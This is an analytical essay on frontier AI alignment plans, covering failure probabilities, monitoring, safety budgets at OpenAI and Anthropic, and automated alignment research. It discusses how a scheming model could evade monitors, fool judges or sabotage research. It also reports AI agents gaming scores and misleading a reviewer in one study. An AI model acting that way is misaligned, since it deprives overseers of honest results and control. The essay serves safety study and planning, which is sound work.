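Shah and colleagues concede that accelerating progress could leave very little time for safeguards. They propose using AI to speed up safety research as well. The second condition therefore depends partly on the conditions about using AI for alignment, and if those fail, Google may also run out of time.

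They acknowledge that testing is difficult. A threshold such as "can help an amateur build a bioweapon" needs a lot of interpretation, and nobody can ethically let an amateur try, so testers use substitutes such as multiple-choice questions. They also call it an open question how hard testers should work to bring out a capability. They cite a case in which techniques such as letting models use tools and reason step by step improved results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times. A company that tested without those techniques would have badly underestimated the models.

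Dickens somewhat overstates how much Google relies on AI to align AI. Shah and colleagues regard automation as a way to speed up alignment research, not as their main aim, although they expect it to become essential if AI systems make human researchers obsolete. But the fifth condition is harder to meet than he suggests. He allows that Google might safely use a helper it hasn't aligned, whereas Shah and colleagues say that only an aligned model can do the job of aligning its successor. Monitoring and restricted access might stop a misaligned helper from causing severe harm, but they wouldn't make it "try its best" at that job, and sabotage in novel research would be hard to detect.

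Shah and colleagues leave the sixth condition largely open. They accept that safety research may need more investment if AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, but they defer the question of how. The seventh condition looks doubtful as worded. Google is planning for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, a level at which it expects severe risks. An AI able to solve alignment would probably be at least that capable, so its safety would depend on containment. On the eighth, Shah and colleagues expect each generation of AI to help align the next, so no single model has to solve the whole problem. But errors could build up. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, ten steps in a row would succeed only about 60% of the time.

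Some of the paper's assumptions have also become less secure. It sets aside the risk that a model's goals might drift as it learns new concepts during its work. This was partly because models were poor at learning unfamiliar tasks on the spot, the skill tested by the ARC-AGI benchmark, and partly because their architecture limited how much step-by-step reasoning they could do. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the original version of that benchmark, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5*. The looped design reported for OpenAI's Astra may loosen the architectural limit. These changes don't show that models' goals now drift, but they weaken Google's reasons for waiting to address that risk.

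The consequences of a failed assumption also matter. Google assumes that present methods will keep producing more capable AI. If progress stalls, much of the plan becomes unnecessary, which does little harm. But if a new kind of AI replaces the present one, much of the plan becomes unsuitable just when developers need it.

### Combining the conditions

Suppose each of the eight conditions independently has a 90% chance of holding. The 90% figure is invented, since Dickens gives no probabilities. The chance that all eight hold is then 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 43%. A plan that needs all of its conditions to hold can therefore be more likely to fail than to work, even if each condition will probably hold.

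Now suppose each condition has a backup that works half the time when the condition fails. Each part of the plan then succeeds with probability 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.5), or 95%, and the whole plan succeeds 66% of the time, so even mediocre backups help a lot. Dickens calls a plan with such alternatives "breadth-first", and thinks breadth matters most at the level of overall strategy. The broadest plan he knows of is by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who consider four possible futures and favour building the means to halt dangerous AI development. Halting could still work if every technical method failed, but it depends on governments cooperating, which is itself a demanding condition.

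If a developer can prepare only one backup, it should usually cover the condition least likely to hold. Suppose a plan depends on eight independent conditions, seven with a 95% chance of holding and one with a 60% chance. The plan then has a 42% chance of working. A backup that works half the time when its condition fails raises this to 56% if it covers the weakest condition, but only to 43% if it covers one of the others.

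These calculations all assume that failures are independent, which they rarely are. A shared cause can make it more likely that all the conditions hold, because failures that happen together affect fewer possible futures. With eight conditions that each have a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all hold is 90% if they always fail together and 20% if no two ever fail together.

A backup matters only when the main method has failed, so it helps much less if whatever breaks the main method usually breaks the backup too. If a backup works in only a tenth of the cases where its main method fails, the plan succeeds 47% of the time, barely more than the 43% with no backups.

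*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example. If ten safety techniques each have a 10% chance of failing and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, and nine of the ten add no protection. Even a small shared weakness makes the first figure far too low. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Alex can recognise every test and evade every monitor, and that this would defeat all ten techniques. The chance that they all fail is then at least 1%, and adding more techniques of the same kind would not let Magma reduce it below that.

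To find such weaknesses, Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques against seven general ways in which a technique might fail. They judge three techniques cheap enough for companies to adopt readily: training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three share five weaknesses:

- AI becomes very capable, or becomes more capable very suddenly.
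- The model starts deceiving people early in its training.
- Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour, as when training on insecure code made models misbehave in unrelated areas.
- Checking a task is about as hard as doing it.
- Good behaviour learned in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

A company that uses all three has much less protection than the number suggests.

Some techniques complement each other better. Debate between two AIs could expose a deceptive model, but it fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity directly, isn't affected by collusion but might miss deception that began early. In Dung and Mai's analysis, alignment training that generalises badly is the only one of the seven problems that would defeat both. They knew of no frontier model trained with debate, so the combination is still a research idea.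 They also acknowledge that their verdicts are rough. They say in one passage that iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, may be prone to deception, and in another that it doesn't have this weakness.

This argument implies that a less reliable backup can be better than a more reliable one if it is less likely to fail when the main method does. Suppose Magma's main method fails 10% of the time. One backup fails only 20% of the time overall, but it fails in nine out of ten cases where the main method does, so there is a 9% chance that both fail. Another backup fails half the time, but independently of the main method, so the chance that both fail is 5%.

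A commenter on *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* suggests combining many measures that take few resources and don't interfere with one another, such as writing many stories about well-behaved AI for models to learn from. If ten such measures each had an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 40%. The chance would probably be lower if all ten relied on training text, because they would tend to fail together.

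### Sorting failures by kind

The right fix for a failure depends on its cause. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates misaligned AI, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment because they may have different causes or need different safeguards. An alignment plan also has to distinguish between several ways its technical methods could fail.

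| Failure | Earliest visible sign | Change to the default plan |
|---|---|---|
| The judge is fooled | Slower, better-informed checks reject work that the usual judges passed | Recheck a random sample of passed work in depth, and stop rewarding the model on tasks where the two checks often disagree |
| The model behaves differently outside tests | The model misbehaves more in tests that it doesn't recognise as tests | Build tests from records of real work, and widen the model's permissions gradually |
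| The method stops working at higher capability | Judges miss more planted faults with each new model | Take smaller steps in capability, and strengthen the method before each one |
| The company skips its own steps | Managers shorten reviews, grant exceptions or redefine thresholds before a release | Give someone outside the product team the power to stop a release, and publish every exception |
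| A rival acts first | Rivals' releases suggest that the lead is shorter than the remaining safety work | Do the most valuable safety work first, prepare a shorter version of the plan, and start talking to rivals early |

These failures can also cause one another. A company with a shrinking lead is tempted to shorten its reviews, and may then miss that the model is fooling its judges. The sign that a rival is advancing is the least dependable of the five, because companies keep much of their progress secret.

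The row about higher capability shows how expecting a failure can change a plan. In version 1 of the default plan, people judge Alex's scheduling software with help from an AI assistant. Magma expects judging it to get harder as Alex improves. Dung and Mai know of no demonstration that training on AI feedback works when the AI judge is much weaker than the model it judges.

To predict the failure, Magma's engineers ask each new version of Alex to hide faults in the software, keep a list of them, and count how many the judges miss. Suppose the judges missed 4% with one version, 8% with the next and 16% with the current one. If the trend continues, they will miss 32% with the next one. Magma has decided not to train Alex on this kind of work if the judges miss more than 20%, so its present plan would stop working then.

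Magma could train a model that is only half a step more capable. If a full step doubles the misses, half a step multiplies them by about 1.4, to 23%, which is still too many. Magma could instead take the full step and add a second assistant that catches half of all faults. But when Magma tries the second assistant on the faults that the first one missed, it catches only a quarter of them, because both learned from similar examples. Adding it would therefore cut the misses from 32% to 24%, rather than to the 16% expected if the two assistants failed independently. Taking only half a step and also adding the second assistant would bring the misses down to about 17%.

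Magma therefore changes its plan: it will train half a step, use both assistants, and plant faults again before going further. It will plant about 1,000 of them, because with only 200, a measured rate of 17% could easily mean a true rate of 12% or 22%. Whatever the result, engineers will keep reading changes to network permissions themselves. These steps use up some of Magma's lead. A scheming Alex might also plant only faults that it expects the judges to find, so people and other models should plant some too.

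### Choosing research by expected failure

If a failure has no adequate fix, it becomes a candidate for research. Shlegeris assumes that a developer in Magma's position is handling alignment sensibly, then asks how technical research done now could improve its plan. A new technique has to be better than what the developer would have used anyway, so an obviously useful idea can be a poor choice for an outside researcher.

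Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain failure is 10% likely. One technique would prevent half of such failures, but developers are 90% likely to invent it without help. Working on it reduces the risk by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1, or half a percentage point. A second technique would prevent only a fifth, but developers are 10% likely to invent it without help. Working on it reduces the risk by 1.8 points.

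Shlegeris sorts research into five classes, according to why someone would believe that a finished project had helped:

- "Ready to go" research produces a technique that a developer would use at once, such as training AIs to criticise other AIs' answers.
- "Worst-case" research looks for methods that would work whatever future models turn out to be like.
- "Gain of function" research deliberately produces models that misbehave in the feared ways, so that researchers can study the problem and test remedies on it.
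- "Low-hanging fruit" is cheap, easy work that seems relevant, even if nobody has a strong argument for it.
- "Big if true" research would be enormously valuable if it succeeded. His main example is work on models' internals, which in early 2023 had not, as far as he knew, produced a technique that was ready to use.

Shlegeris expected low-hanging fruit to become more valuable once researchers could produce realistic failures, because they could then see which simple techniques worked. Some of those failures now exist. Models trained on insecure code misbehaved broadly, and Dung and Mai cite tentative evidence of models that pretend to be aligned. By Shlegeris's reasoning, researchers in late 2026 should be trying many simple ideas on such models. He also expected there to be too little time left for worst-case and big-if-true research.

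Dung and Mai would favour research on techniques whose weaknesses differ from those of techniques already in use. They also single out how alignment training generalises, because six of their seven techniques could fail if it generalises badly.

Shlegeris wasn't sure that choosing research this way had helped him much. He guessed that his work over the previous year was perhaps twice as good as it would have been if he had hardly thought about the future. But he also said he would probably have done about as well by deciding it would be nice to know what happens inside neural networks and then doing good science. These estimates are hard to reconcile, and a doubling would have justified a good deal of thought. He called his approach a controversial bet and thought he might regret it within a year.

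Better techniques mainly help companies that are trying to prevent AI takeover. Borrowing Yudkowsky's phrase "death with dignity", Shlegeris contrasts "high dignity" failures, in which a company uses every good technique available and its AI still takes over, with "low dignity" failures, in which people barely try. He finds both plausible. If two-thirds of the risk came from companies that weren't trying, a perfect technique that only careful companies used would not reduce that two-thirds.

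Making safety cheaper, or harder for a company to go without, would reduce that part of the risk. A technique that costs almost nothing may be more valuable than a better but expensive one, because a careless company might actually use it. Dung and Mai doubt that private developers will pay for the most expensive techniques they examined, and suggest that publicly funded projects are better placed to develop them.

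### Unforeseen failures and invented numbers

No list will include every possible failure. Shah and colleagues say that if AI leapt from chatbots to systems that could do all human work, they would very likely have missed some major problem. They count on gradual progress to reveal flaws in their assumptions early enough to correct them. Redwood Research's *planning for extreme ai risks* likewise presents its plan for Magma as a rough playbook to revise as events unfold.

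General precautions, such as narrow permissions and gradual release, limit the damage even from failures that nobody listed. A company can estimate how incomplete its list of expected failures is by checking how many of its past incidents, including those of 2026, were on the list beforehand. If most weren't, it should put more effort into general precautions and less into specific repairs.

Invented probabilities can mislead too, and Sienicki and Sienicki decline to put a number on the chance of extinction. A long enough list of conditions makes any plan look hopeless. If someone splits a condition that is 90% likely into three that each sound 90% likely, the estimate for that condition drops to 73%. Small changes in the guesses also change the result greatly. Eight independent conditions all hold 17% of the time if each is 80% likely, and 66% of the time if each is 95% likely.

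These sums are therefore a poor way to predict whether a plan will work, but they can still help a developer choose between repairs. If several possible backups are equally reliable, independent and affordable, the one that covers the weakest condition helps most, so Magma only has to judge which condition is weakest, not the exact probabilities. It should judge each condition assuming the earlier ones have held, so that it doesn't count the same problem twice. If lowering one guess from 90% to 80% would change its choice of repair, it should try to improve that guess before spending much on either repair.

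## Dividing staff, computing power and time

Once a developer has chosen a repair, it has to devote staff, computing power and time to it. It also needs these to serve its customers and to make its next model more capable.

Claims about these budgets can be vague. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote in its policy newsletter that it was "investing the engineering work, time, and computing resources needed" to meet higher standards. OpenAI mentioned all three budgets there but didn't commit to an amount for any of them.

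### Why outsiders struggle to measure the budgets

"Safety" can mean several kinds of work besides alignment. Security engineers protect the model from theft, which is important, but hiring more of them won't make the model honest. Other staff build misuse filters, which block requests such as help building a bomb, or improve reliability so that the product makes fewer mistakes. If Magma has 15 people on alignment, 35 on security, 40 on filters and 10 on reliability, it can truthfully claim a safety staff of 100, although only 15 of them work on whether Alex deceives its judges.

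A percentage means little unless readers know what total it is based on. If Magma uses 2,000 chips for safety, that is 20% of the 10,000 chips it has for research but 4% of the 50,000 it has altogether. Both figures are correct, but Magma will probably publicize the first because it is larger.

The budgets also depend on one another. Suppose each of 20 alignment researchers needs 100 chips to run experiments, but the team has only 500 chips, so three-quarters of the experiments have to wait. If Magma doubles the team without adding chips, it can announce that it has doubled its alignment staff, but it will run no more experiments than before.

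Testing time is hard to measure because people disagree about when it starts. A company might test early versions of a model for four months and the final version for three days. Its managers can then say it tested for four months, while its critics can say three days.

### Ways to spend slack

Shlegeris describes Magma's problem as choosing where to use its slack, meaning how much efficiency it can give up without losing the race. A company that would immediately lose if it used its AI any less than fully has no slack.

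| Way to spend slack | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Do less with AI | Pay people to look for security holes instead of asking Alex | Salaries, and slower work |
| Use weaker models | Give the scheduling software to an older model | More computing power for the same work, and some tasks become impossible |
| Use a safer but less effective training method | Train Alex to imitate human answers instead of rewarding answers that people like | Alex shows less of what it knows and people don't |
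| Test and study more | Run more alignment tests, or fund more alignment research | Staff, computing power and delay |
| Demand clearer reasoning | Reject software that Alex can't explain | Slower answers, and some good solutions lost |
| Avoid risky uses | Let Alex order the staff lunches but keep it away from nuclear launch codes | Whatever Alex would have saved on the risky job |

The last example is Shlegeris's own. If Alex could save a million dollars on either job, Magma should choose the saving on lunch and forgo the other. Magma can also combine a little of each approach.

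Magma can compare safety measures more easily if it converts what each one uses into weeks of lead. Suppose it leads by eight weeks and its project would take 40 weeks without these measures. A safer training method that slows all its work by about 10% would add four weeks. Keeping Alex out of the riskiest jobs would slow the work by 5%, adding two weeks. Three weeks of extra tests would bring the total delay to nine weeks, one more than Magma's lead.

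Magma should cut whatever reduces the risk least per week of work. In practice it will be tempted to cut the tests, whether or not they reduce the risk least, because they come last, when the other six weeks have already been used. A developer can protect its tests by setting their length before it knows how much of its lead will be left.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power for alignment in July 2023. It said that over the next four years it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had already secured to working out how to align AI much smarter than people. A new team called Superalignment, led by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, aimed to solve the problem within that time, largely by building AI that could do the research.

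OpenAI's pledge was unusual in specifying the total from which the promised fifth would be calculated, but that total was fixed at the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. Suppose OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, a hypothetical rate. A fifth of the 2023 amount would then be 10% of the total after one year, 5% after two and just over 1% after four. The pledge also had no public schedule, so OpenAI could keep it by providing most of the computing power near the end of the pledge period.

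Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved Superalignment less than a year after announcing it. Several people told Fortune (2024) that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Researchers could request extra computing power, called "flex" compute, between quarterly budget meetings, but these people said executives routinely rejected Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Neither responded to Fortune.

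Fortune's sources were anonymous, but Leike also said publicly that his team had been unable to get computing power and other resources for "crucial" work, according to the news site techyes. He didn't confirm the percentage.

OpenAI dissolved the team when only ten of the 48 months had passed. Until then, the company still had time to keep its promise, and an even spread would have given the team only about a fifth of the promised total by that point. But the remaining time doesn't explain why executives kept refusing requests from a team that was still owed so much computing power.

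In early 2026, researchers at OpenAI still had to apply to top executives for computing "credits" to start a project, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Responding to a complaint that OpenAI favoured ChatGPT over research, Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told the newspaper that long-term, foundational research accounted for "the majority of our compute and investment". His answer doesn't show how much went to safety, because long-term research includes work on making models more capable.

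### Newer figures from OpenAI

In August 2026, OpenAI said that its new safety monitoring added about 20% computing overhead, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that this is an addition to the inference (the computing needed to run a model) that OpenAI monitors, not a share of its chips, budget or researchers. It is therefore different from the 20% in OpenAI's Superalignment promise, though readers could easily confuse the two.

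For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitoring covers reinforcement learning and tests in which the model uses tools. It also covers all use of Astra. How much computing power the monitoring takes depends heavily on the kind of work, presumably because some work more often triggers the classifiers, which then call in automated investigators that use more computing power.

Suppose OpenAI uses 100 units of computing power, and monitoring takes 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If OpenAI has to monitor 40 units, monitoring adds 8, or about 7% of the new total of 108. If OpenAI had to monitor only 10 units, monitoring would take up about 2% of the total, and if it monitored everything, about 17%. OpenAI could truthfully report a 20% overhead in all three cases.

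Chen gave another figure in an interview with MIT Technology Review in late September. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises him as saying that OpenAI had shifted between 5% and 10% of its computing resources from training towards safety. As worded, this is a share of OpenAI's computing resources, not of its training budget. But "computing resources" could mean every computer that OpenAI uses, including those that answer ChatGPT's customers, or only those available to the researchers Chen oversees. If research had 60% of the total, the shift under the second meaning would be between 3% and 6% of the total.

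On the larger reading, OpenAI would have made a substantial sacrifice. If training had been using half of its computing power, moving 10% of the total out of training would have cut training's share by a fifth. Over a year, that would have delayed progress by up to about ten weeks. The delay would probably have been shorter, because a fifth less computing power usually slows progress by less than a fifth.

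Chen's figure is a change, so it can't be used to work out how much computing power safety had before or has now. It probably overlaps with the monitoring overhead, since Chen said that OpenAI now monitors all its training runs, which uses computing power. It would therefore be wrong to add the two figures together, or to treat either as a successor to the Superalignment pledge, which was for research.

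It's also unclear which work Chen counts as safety. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a secondhand account of reporting by The Information, says that since the spring OpenAI's safety staff have answered to Chen and its security staff to its president, Greg Brockman. If so, Chen's 5–10% may leave out security. Anthropic groups security with alignment when it announces staff moves, so the two companies' figures may not cover the same work.

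### Staff

Anthropic has given the clearest recent numbers on reassigning staff. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company first moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that do reinforcement learning, train models on text and run the finished models. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic said it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical team leaders. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work during 2026.

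The combined total of nearly 300 people would be misleading. It includes work on privacy and reliability, which is worthwhile but which customers would also expect of an ordinary software company. Even the two smaller groups were split among four kinds of work. Security must have needed many people, since Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

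Anthropic moved people to safety work instead of hiring them, which matters because a transfer also takes staff away from capability work. Suppose Magma has 500 people making models more capable and 50 working on safety, a ratio of ten to one. Hiring 100 more safety staff would lower the ratio to about 3.3 to one. Moving 100 people across would lower it to about 2.7 to one and slow capability work, giving the safety staff more time. People from reinforcement learning may also know better than a newcomer where a training task can be cheated. They will still need time to learn alignment research, and the company can move them back just as quickly.

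The best public count of OpenAI's AGI safety staff dates from August 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had been working on the safety of AGI, AI that can do most work as well as people. He said people had given up individually, not in a coordinated walkout. Kokotajlo had resigned that April and was a critic of the company, and his count left out staff who worked on the safety of existing products. But he had worked with many of the AGI safety staff, and his numbers are consistent with the departures made public that year.

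OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its mission alignment team in February 2026. According to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026), the company had described the latter team's purpose as keeping its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". OpenAI gave the team's members other roles and made its former leader "chief futurist". Members of a dissolved team may continue their work elsewhere in the company, but they no longer have a manager whose only job is to argue for that work when the company divides up its computing power.

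A developer can't fill safety posts with money alone if the people who want to do safety work don't want to do it there. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained the departure of so many safety researchers by telling the New Yorker that his "vibes" didn't really fit with much of traditional AI safety. Some of those who had left earlier founded Anthropic.

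Less information is available about the other large developers. Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team wrote in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% the year before and by 37% so far that year. The team had therefore almost doubled, but these percentages don't show how large it was. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to work on generative AI, where it said they would continue to support responsible development. CNN reported in January 2026 that the safety team at Elon Musk's company xAI, which was already small, had lost three senior people within a few weeks.

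These figures can't be used to rank companies, because they come from different years and the definition of safety varies by source. They are better evidence of the direction of change within one company. OpenAI's AGI safety staff shrank in 2024, in contrast to Anthropic's transfers in 2026.

### Time for testing

Reports of shortened tests at OpenAI go back at least to GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024. That July, employees told the Washington Post that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a launch date, and that it had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff.

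In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testers only days to assess new models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. One tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

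Automation works well for some tests. Suppose a model tries to disable its monitor once in every 10,000 tasks. Testers need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, and a large company can run that many in a day. But automated tests cover only what their designers thought of. Someone has to think of combining two tools in a strange way, or of asking the model to plan an attack in small, innocent-looking pieces. The GPT-4 tester's account suggests that such ideas can take weeks, and faster computers don't shorten that time much.

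Faster progress makes long tests harder to justify inside a company. If a developer releases a major model every 52 weeks, eight weeks of testing take up 15% of the cycle. At the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR estimated for Anthropic, the same cycle would last about 27 weeks, and eight weeks of testing would take up nearly 30% of it. Keeping testing at 15% would mean cutting it to about four weeks.

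The newest figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. OpenAI says its new requirements, including the safety review at each stage, slow its releases. Since much of this work happens during training, the number of days between finishing a model and releasing it has become a worse measure of how long OpenAI tests.

Anthropic said in November 2026 that it would try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making later models more capable. It can use the model for alignment, safety and security work as soon as it clears the model for internal use. The rule limits one risky use while people examine the model, but doesn't guarantee two weeks of tests before a public release.

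Amodei wants the law to require all AI developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic has volunteered to wait 14 days, less than a quarter of his proposed minimum. Competition explains some of the gap, because rivals don't have to wait at all. But if problems take two months to find, as some did with GPT-4, a 14-day wait will usually end before developers find them.

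### What outsiders can grade and check

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade companies. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company scored above a D for "existential safety", which covers preparations for controlling AI at or above human level.

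These grades came before the incidents and staff moves of 2026. They are an imperfect guide to the three budgets, because the graders depend mainly on what companies publish or tell them. A company with a well-written policy and five people to carry it out could score higher than one with a hundred people and no policy. The low grades for existential safety are more informative, since every company had a strong reason to show the graders a convincing plan if it had one.

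Assessors inside a company can see more than those outside. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo, which tests models for scheming, is sending six people for four months, or two person-years of work. They will examine whether training gave OpenAI's models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice if they did. OpenAI has agreed to provide saved copies of models, training data, monitoring records and computing power for independent tests.

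That is far longer than the few days in the Financial Times report, though Apollo is assessing a set of claims about OpenAI's models, not clearing one model for release. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Apollo's publishing rules would make it hard to expose a broken promise about resources. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a researcher told Apollo that executives kept refusing her team's requests for chips, as people told Fortune in 2024, Apollo couldn't publish this without OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence. It could still report that OpenAI had declined to confirm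 something and explain how that limited its conclusions.

### Questions for a claimed allocation

An outsider without that access can still check what a company's claim does not specify. Anthropic's announcement of November 2026 is a good example because it is more detailed than most.

| Question | Anthropic's transfer of staff |
|---|---|
| How much, and as a share of what? | Dozens of people and then more than 100, with no total in Mathur's report to compare them with |
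| Which kind of safety? | Alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards together |
| What did the company take it from? | For the first group, mainly the teams that train and run its models |
| Do the other budgets match? | New high-security computing clusters and a six-week training delay, but no figure for alignment experiments |
| Would the company have done it anyway? | Probably some of the security work, which also protects its trade secrets |
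| How long will it last? | No end date, and no promise to keep people there |
| Who can check it? | The independent evaluators Anthropic has begun to admit, if it lets them see staffing records |

The announcement does well on the third question. Taking people from the teams that make models stronger is a sacrifice that a company's rivals would notice, and a company that only wanted good publicity could have moved people whose absence mattered less. The delay is also more credible than an unspecified investment of time, because outsiders will eventually see when the next model arrives.

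It does worse on the second and sixth. If 90 of the 100 people went to security, Anthropic would be much harder to steal from but not much better at telling whether its model was scheming. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls the company's measures voluntary first steps that it hopes to formalise over time, so for now Anthropic could move everyone back without breaking a promise. The company could settle most of these doubts by publishing the number of people who work on alignment alone and their share of its research computing power, then publishing both figures again six months later.

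## Giving alignment research to AI systems

A company with too few alignment researchers and too little time can have AI systems do the research, and most plans for a short deadline rely on this. Suppose Magma needs 30 months of alignment research before it can safely build Alex's successor, but leads its nearest rival by only three months. If copies of Alex made the research ten times faster, Magma could finish just in time.

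But suppose people have to do a fifth of the work at their own speed, because only they can judge whether the results are right. That fifth takes six months and the rest takes 2.4, so Magma needs 8.4 months. The project can't take less than six months, however fast Alex becomes. Magma could skip the checking, but it would be trusting a model whose honesty is in doubt.

### From Superalignment to the current plans

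In 2023 OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build an AI alignment researcher at about human level and use it to align more powerful systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the plan may have ended with the team, but OpenAI's March 2028 target for an AI researcher shows the company still has a similar aim.

Much of Redwood Research's advice to Magma also rests on the hope that AI can do safety research. Until AI speeds up AI software research more than about threefold, Redwood advises Magma to increase capability aggressively and spend most of its safety resources on preparation, including preparing to get safety research out of AI. This makes sense if AI labour will soon be worth far more than human labour is now. If AI turns out to be bad at safety research, Magma will have moved closer to dangerous AI while putting off work it expected AI to do.

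The AI 2040 alignment roadmap, a rough draft that Ryan Greenblatt co-wrote, covers a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. It expects AI to speed up safety research less than capability research, because safety research is less conceptually clear and harder to verify. One of its estimates puts the safety speed-up at the capability speed-up raised to the power of 0.6, so a fifteenfold speed-up in capability research would mean about a fivefold one in safety research. At those rates, the company could do 45 months of capability work in three months, but only about 15 months of safety work.

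### Failures that come with a score

The strongest evidence that AI can already do some alignment research comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known failures in small open models, including deception, power seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

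For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a training method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results. Once a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could read one another's findings before trying again. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and they never saw the test questions.

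A method's score is the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closes. If training raises the share of cases in which a model is honest from 60% to 80%, it has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%.

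For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents hadn't been told about. The methods chosen for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced misbehaviour in almost all simulated conversations designed to provoke it. But when agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. Automating this work therefore still requires someone to build several good tests first.

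Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers, who had 2.5 years' experience on average, to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, which took the agents 6.4 hours on average. For three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's other abilities.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and the scoring errors followed a bell curve, the best score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. With four methods, about the number of human ideas per failure, it would be only about one. It is harder to dismiss the finding that agents given a human idea in 30 runs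 did about as well as agents that chose their own direction in another 30.

Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported result. However, Claude Opus 4.8 also judged the suspected cases, so it may have missed tricks that it would have used itself. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

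In the trial most like the Superalignment plan, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet raised the early model's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet was optimising for that audit, which covered only the ten failures. The small gap is so far weak evidence about the model's alignment as a whole.

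This kind of automation can help with failures that people already know how to measure. When a failure is new or rare, agents have nothing to optimise, and when a failure appears only after days of work, the automation becomes much slower. It is especially poorly suited to scheming, because a scheming model would try to score well on any test it recognised.

### Questions without a score

The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did badly when the task had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent, which had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and separate credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as conference reviewers would, in what Kirgis and colleagues call a "shadow evaluation".

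One paper, partly by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, was about how far people can control the personas that language models adopt, a topic close to alignment research. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given unfamiliar kinds of data. On a scale from 1 to 6, the agent's persona paper received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

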